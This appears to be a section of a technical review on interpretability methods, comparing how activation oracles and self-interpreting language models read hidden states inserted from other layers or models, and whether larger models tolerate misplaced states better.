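Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the same states it will later read can make it less accurate. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, then trained an oracle on each copy's hidden states. On models trained to hint at the word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered it 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

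The information still reached the oracle, since probes could identify the secret word from its late hidden states at well above chance. Removing the fine-tuned changes from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability. The oracle had apparently learned not to turn this information into an answer, possibly because the secret was present throughout its training states but almost never useful for the training questions.

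According to their appendix, they took states from layer 18 and added them at the oracle's layer 18 with a multiplier of 1. If so, the base oracle's 94% shows that a trained oracle can also accept states in the middle of the model, where they already have about the right norm. But they also write that the training followed the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues, which inserts states after the second layer, so the target layer is uncertain. The study didn't vary the layer or strength.

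### Similar models make better readers

A model may also read an inserted state more easily if it resembles the model's own states. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned five models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each feature at the embedding layer. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, they also trained a matrix for each source layer to convert the vectors into the reading model's space.

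A language-model judge compared the descriptions with the known labels. The researchers also measured how well a description predicted which tokens had hidden states aligned with the vector. The prediction scores below are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Reading model | Features: match with labels | Features: prediction | Ordinary hidden states: prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
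| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix fitted in advance | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting matrix | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Llama-3-8B described the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did itself. The less closely related models did almost as well on features but much worse on ordinary hidden states, which were not in their fine-tuning data. Even the untrained Llama-3.1-8B did better on those states than the trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, although its score is an upper bound because it uses the best of five scales. A correction learned from feature directions may therefore fail on the states researchers usually want to describe.

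Training also improved the match with labels far more than it improved the predictions. For features in Llama-3.1-8B, the match rose from 40.1 to 76.2, while the prediction score rose from 36.4 to 45.1. Much of what the model learned was probably how the labels are worded, as with the offset in the adapter experiments.

The best evidence that similarity matters comes from the two versions of the 70B model, which differ only in their starting matrix. For one version, Li, Guo and colleagues first fitted the matrix to bring the smaller model's states close to the larger model's on ordinary text, which raised the score on hidden states from 12.6 to 33.8. Some of the gain may come from fitting the matrix on ordinary hidden states, which the other version had never received, rather than from similarity itself.

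In their early tests with untrained models, inserting vectors at the embedding layer worked about as well as inserting them a few layers later. But even trained readers performed poorly when the vectors inserted at the embedding layer came from outside the residual stream. The researchers suspect that a vector has to be inserted into the same kind of place it came from.

Models similar to the source model also needed much less training. With 1,024 examples per source layer, less than 1% of the full set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66%. Perhaps Llama mostly had to learn to report content it could already process, while Qwen also had to learn how another model represents that content.

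## Whether larger models tolerate misplaced states better

SelfIE's main results came from a model with 70 billion parameters, so its success with states inserted at layer 3 may depend on size. But a larger model can write better descriptions without being more tolerant of misplaced states, where tolerance means losing little accuracy when a state comes from another layer or has the wrong norm. Suppose a small model correctly describes 30% of well-placed states and 20% of misplaced ones, while a large model manages 60% and 40%. The two models are equally tolerant, because both lose a third of their accuracy when states are misplaced.

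### Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Pepper and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, repeating their Wikipedia topic test on four Qwen 2.5 models. For each model, they trained one full-matrix adapter on topic vectors from the middle half of the layers, then searched about 50,000 topics for the ones closest to each description. Their main score, recall@100, is the share of held-out topics that ranked among the 100 closest to their own descriptions.

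To account for larger models knowing more topics and writing better, the researchers added a control based on the party game Taboo. They gave each model the name of a topic and asked for a description that avoided the name, any part of it and obvious synonyms. They scored these descriptions with the same search. The control score leveled off at an intermediate model size, while the adapter's score kept rising up to 72 billion parameters, so the gap between the two narrowed. From this, they conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than general capability. As a further control, they compared the models on only the 1,559 topics that all four could describe well enough for the right topic to rank first. They plot both comparisons but don't list the scores.

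The control doesn't account for differences between the adapters:

| Model | Layers | Entries per hidden state | Adapter parameters | Source layers used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 12.8 million | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 5,120 | 26.2 million | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 26.2 million | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80 | 8,192 | 67.1 million | 40 |

The adapter for the largest model had five times as many parameters as the one for the smallest, and nearly three times as many source layers to learn from. Some of the improvement may come from these differences. The control is also not a true upper limit, because the adapter's descriptions could name the topic and the control's could not. Once the control score had leveled off, any improvement in the adapter would narrow the gap.

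These results are weak evidence about tolerance, because the adapter corrects each vector's length, offset and direction before it enters the model. The results without an adapter are more relevant, and there recall@100 stayed below 2% at every size, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. However, this comparison used only one vector length. For Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the best of six lengths raised recall@100 without training from 0.9% to 17.2%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of six lengths gave only 3.1%. Testing more lengths in the larger Qwen models might reveal a difference that did not appear at the fixed length.

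Models of similar size also differed widely. With the simple scale-and-offset adapter, the right topic ranked first for 79.4% of topics in Llama 3.1 8B, 46.9% in Gemma 2 9B and 8.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Comparing sizes across model families would therefore be nearly meaningless.

One result does hint that the 32B model is more tolerant than the 14B model. It did better on average over the middle half of the layers, but worse at each model's best source layer, where the right topic ranked first for 32.3% of topics, compared with 39.9% for the 14B model. The 32B model's results must therefore have varied less between source layers. But one adapter served all the layers, so the adapter may have learned to handle them more evenly without the model itself being more tolerant.

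Pepper and colleagues note that the best source layer in the 32B model was at 38% of its depth, compared with 63% to 73% in the other three models. They suggest that the 32B model forms the relevant meanings early and uses many of its remaining layers to refine its output.

### Other comparisons between sizes

The same researchers also tested SAE features in two Llama models. The table shows how often a text written to fit a feature's description activated that feature.

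| Source of the description | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Scale-and-offset adapter | 59.2% | 66.8% |
| Original label | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Original label and five paraphrases | 56.1% | 60.4% |

Without training, the larger model scored 11.7 points higher. Each model also wrote the texts used to test its descriptions, so the 70B model could have scored higher just by writing better texts. The original labels scored nearly the same with both models, which suggests that this effect was small, although the two models had different SAEs and labels.

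This is the best evidence that a larger frozen model describes inserted vectors more accurately. It is weaker evidence that a larger model tolerates misplaced states better, because the researchers tried several lengths for each vector and didn't compare target layers. The 70B model's descriptions were more reliable on average, but it produced at least one activating text for fewer features (61.9%, compared with 69.1% for the 8B model).

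In Patchscopes, the effect of size depended on the model family. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored the models' entity descriptions against Wikipedia, Vicuna 13B did better than Vicuna 7B, but Pythia 6.9B did better than Pythia 12B. The researchers suggest that the larger Pythia may do more to produce output and less to process the context of its input. Both Pythia models had the same training data, so a difference in data can't explain why the smaller one did better.

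Vicuna 13B also generally described Vicuna 7B's states better than the 7B model did. Since the states came from the same model in both cases, the improvement must come from the larger model or the fitted map that converted the states for it. Better language ability in the larger model could explain it. All these tests inserted states at the layer they came from, so they don't measure how well a model tolerates misplaced states.

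Back-patching, which moves states to earlier layers, shows no consistent effect of model size on rescue rates. For patches at the entity, the rate was lower in the larger Llama 2 and Pythia models, even though they had more layer pairs to try. It was higher in the larger Llama 3 model, which had six times as many attempts per question. Each model also had its own set of failed questions.

SelfIE-style decoding shows little sign of failing below some minimum model size. Gemma 2B could define most of the SAE features that researchers checked by hand, and Llama 3.2 1B did better than Llama 3 8B in the purple broccoli experiment. None of these studies reports a size threshold or varies the norm ratio and model size together, so the claim that larger models tolerate misplaced states better remains an inference.

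### Why size might help

There are at least four reasons to expect better results from a larger model, and they make different predictions:

| Possible reason | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Each layer changes the state less | Moving a state by ten layers does less harm in a deeper model, but moving it by half the model's depth does not |
| More layers remain after insertion | An equally bad mismatch does less harm when more layers follow |
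| Hidden states have more entries | Wider models do better even at the same depth |
| The model has better language ability | Descriptions of well-placed and misplaced states improve alike |

Only the first three would make a model more tolerant.

### Smaller steps between layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) found that hidden states at adjacent layers were more alike in larger models. They compared six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, measuring the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers over 10 million tokens after subtracting each layer's average state.

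This could happen simply because larger models divide the same overall change into more steps. Suppose the norm grows fivefold from the bottom of a model to the top, at a constant rate, and every update is at right angles to what is already in the stream. The cosine between two layers is then the ratio of their norms:

| Layers in the model | Cosine between neighbors | Cosine ten layers apart | Norm ratio ten layers apart | Cosine half the model apart |
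|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 0.45 |

Under these assumptions, a deeper model tolerates a ten-layer move much better than a shallower one does, but it tolerates a move across half its depth no better. SelfIE's longest transplants would therefore gain nothing from extra depth. Moving a state from layer 60 to layer 3 of an 80-layer model would still give a norm ratio of 3.1, and the cosine between typical states at the two layers would be only 0.32.

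The Pythia models make it possible to separate depth from size, because the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and the 410-million-parameter model has 24. If only depth mattered, neighboring layers would be less alike in the 1-billion-parameter model. Lawson and colleagues discuss only the overall trend.

They also trained a single SAE on the states from all layers of a model, to see whether the same features appear at different depths. They measured how widely each feature's activity spread across the layers, as a share of the spread for all features combined. This share would be 0% if each feature appeared at only one layer, and 100% if every feature had the same average layer. The values ranged from 54% to 88% and were broadly higher in larger models.

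For a single token, however, a feature was usually active at only one layer or a narrow range of layers. Its spread across layers was about 1% to 10% of its spread over many tokens. For example, a feature might be active at layer 5 for one token and layer 15 for another, without staying active from layer 5 to layer 15 for either.

This is mildly encouraging for transplants, since a direction that carries the same meaning at several layers is more likely to be readable after a move. But the SAE only detects which directions are present, not whether the next layer can use them. It also received standardized vectors, so the results don't show whether models tolerate a wrong norm. And when the researchers first applied tuned-lens maps, which should make the layers more alike, the features unexpectedly became less spread out over layers.

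Csordás and colleagues tested the idea of smaller steps more directly by comparing a shallow model with a deep one. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which took 80 GPU-days. The error for each pair of layers was

error = ‖h_large − map(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. For example, layer 14 of the 28-layer model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the 48-layer model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. This fits the idea that tolerance depends on how far a state moves as a fraction of the model's depth.

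But this was only one pair of models, and some layers were easier to predict from any source layer. A map can also lower the error just by reproducing the target layer's average state, which is the same for every text. Matching depth also doesn't reliably identify the best layer for descriptions, since the 32B Qwen model peaked unusually early.

### Can extra layers repair a state?

A larger model usually has more layers left after an early insertion, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it can change a misplaced state more. If G is the factor by which the typical norm grows between the target layer and the top of the model, the earlier formula for the angle θ that a state with norm ratio k turns becomes

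tan θ = √(G² − 1) / k

The formula does not include the number of layers. If G and k are both 4, the state turns by 44 degrees, whether over 20 layers or 60. Extra layers would help only if they did more than divide the same movement into smaller steps, for example by responding specifically to what is wrong with the state.

Experiments that remove or rearrange layers test how well the other layers work on unusual inputs. *Transformer Layers as Painters* compared the effect of skipping layers in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It describes the importance of different portions of the middle layers as "surprisingly uniform" across these sizes. The groups of similar layers at the beginning and middle of the models also grew in proportion to the total number of layers. Larger models can therefore probably lose more layers, but it is unclear whether they can lose a larger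 fraction of them.

Other experiments in the same paper used mainly Llama 2 7B:

- Running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them, so the layers made useful contributions even to states from the wrong depth.
- Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, far more than skipping them.

Repeating the central layer is like moving a state back by one layer over and over, because each copy receives a state that the same layer has just updated. Short moves can evidently cause serious damage if they accumulate. But repetition isn't always harmful, since running a block of five middle layers twice improved accuracy in Qwen3-8B. These experiments also changed every token's state, whereas a transplant usually leaves the rest of the inspection prompt intact.

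*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) doesn't settle whether size matters either. Csordás and colleagues report that it found models sensitive to skipping early and late layers but not middle ones, and that it did not study the effect of increased depth.

In experiments on the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, skipping layers in the second half of the model for earlier tokens had little effect on later tokens. A larger model therefore has more layers in which other tokens can pick up an inserted state's content, but those layers are still mostly in the first half.

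Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed a weaker version of this pattern, while Qwen3-32B behaved differently. Its lower layers made little use of what earlier layers had computed at previous tokens. Substantial information transfer between tokens began only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer then did most of it. A state inserted near the bottom of this model might have to persist through dozens of layers before the answer tokens could use it. An oversized state could have an advantage, since later updates would displace it more slowly.

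Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models use more of their depth on harder problems. They gave each problem a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affected later tokens. The score didn't increase with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of steps in a question. This is weak evidence against the idea that extra layers are spare capacity for repairing a bad state, although a misplaced state, unlike a hard question, isn't a normal input.

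### Greater width

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√d. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per state and Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192, so the typical size of the cosine falls from 0.016 to 0.011. If the errors in a misplaced state were random, they would interfere less with any particular feature in the wider model.

But many of the errors are systematic. Greater width doesn't reduce the error from the source layer's average state, which points in a fixed direction, or from massive activations, which occupy a few particular coordinates.

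The 14B and 32B Qwen models have equally wide states, so width can't explain why the 32B model did better on average across source layers. Greater size and width also didn't make up for the mismatch between models when Llama-3.1-70B read ordinary hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. Even with training and a fitted matrix, it read them less well than the smaller model did.

### The most sensitive oracle was the largest

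Karvonen and colleagues turned three open models into activation oracles. Only Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly different training loss when they inserted states after the second layer instead of the first. One layer is about 1.3% of Llama's depth, compared with 2.8% of Qwen3-8B's and 2.4% of Gemma-2-9B's. If tolerance depended mainly on how small this step is, the 70B model should have been the least sensitive to the change.

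Norm matching makes a length mismatch an unlikely explanation. The bottom of the model may be an exception to the rule that neighboring layers are alike. In Llama 2 13B, *Transformer Layers as Painters* found that the first layer formed its own similarity group, separate from the next three layers. If Llama 3.3 70B has a similar boundary, the two insertion points lie on opposite sides of it.

Training may also have contributed. Karvonen and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three models, but a batch size of 64 for the 70B model and 16 for the other two. With the same number of examples, the 70B model would have had a quarter as many weight updates, and so less opportunity to adapt to a poor target layer. The result is a clear exception to the claim that larger models are less sensitive to the target layer, but it comes from fine-tuned models, and a frozen 70B model might behave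 differently.
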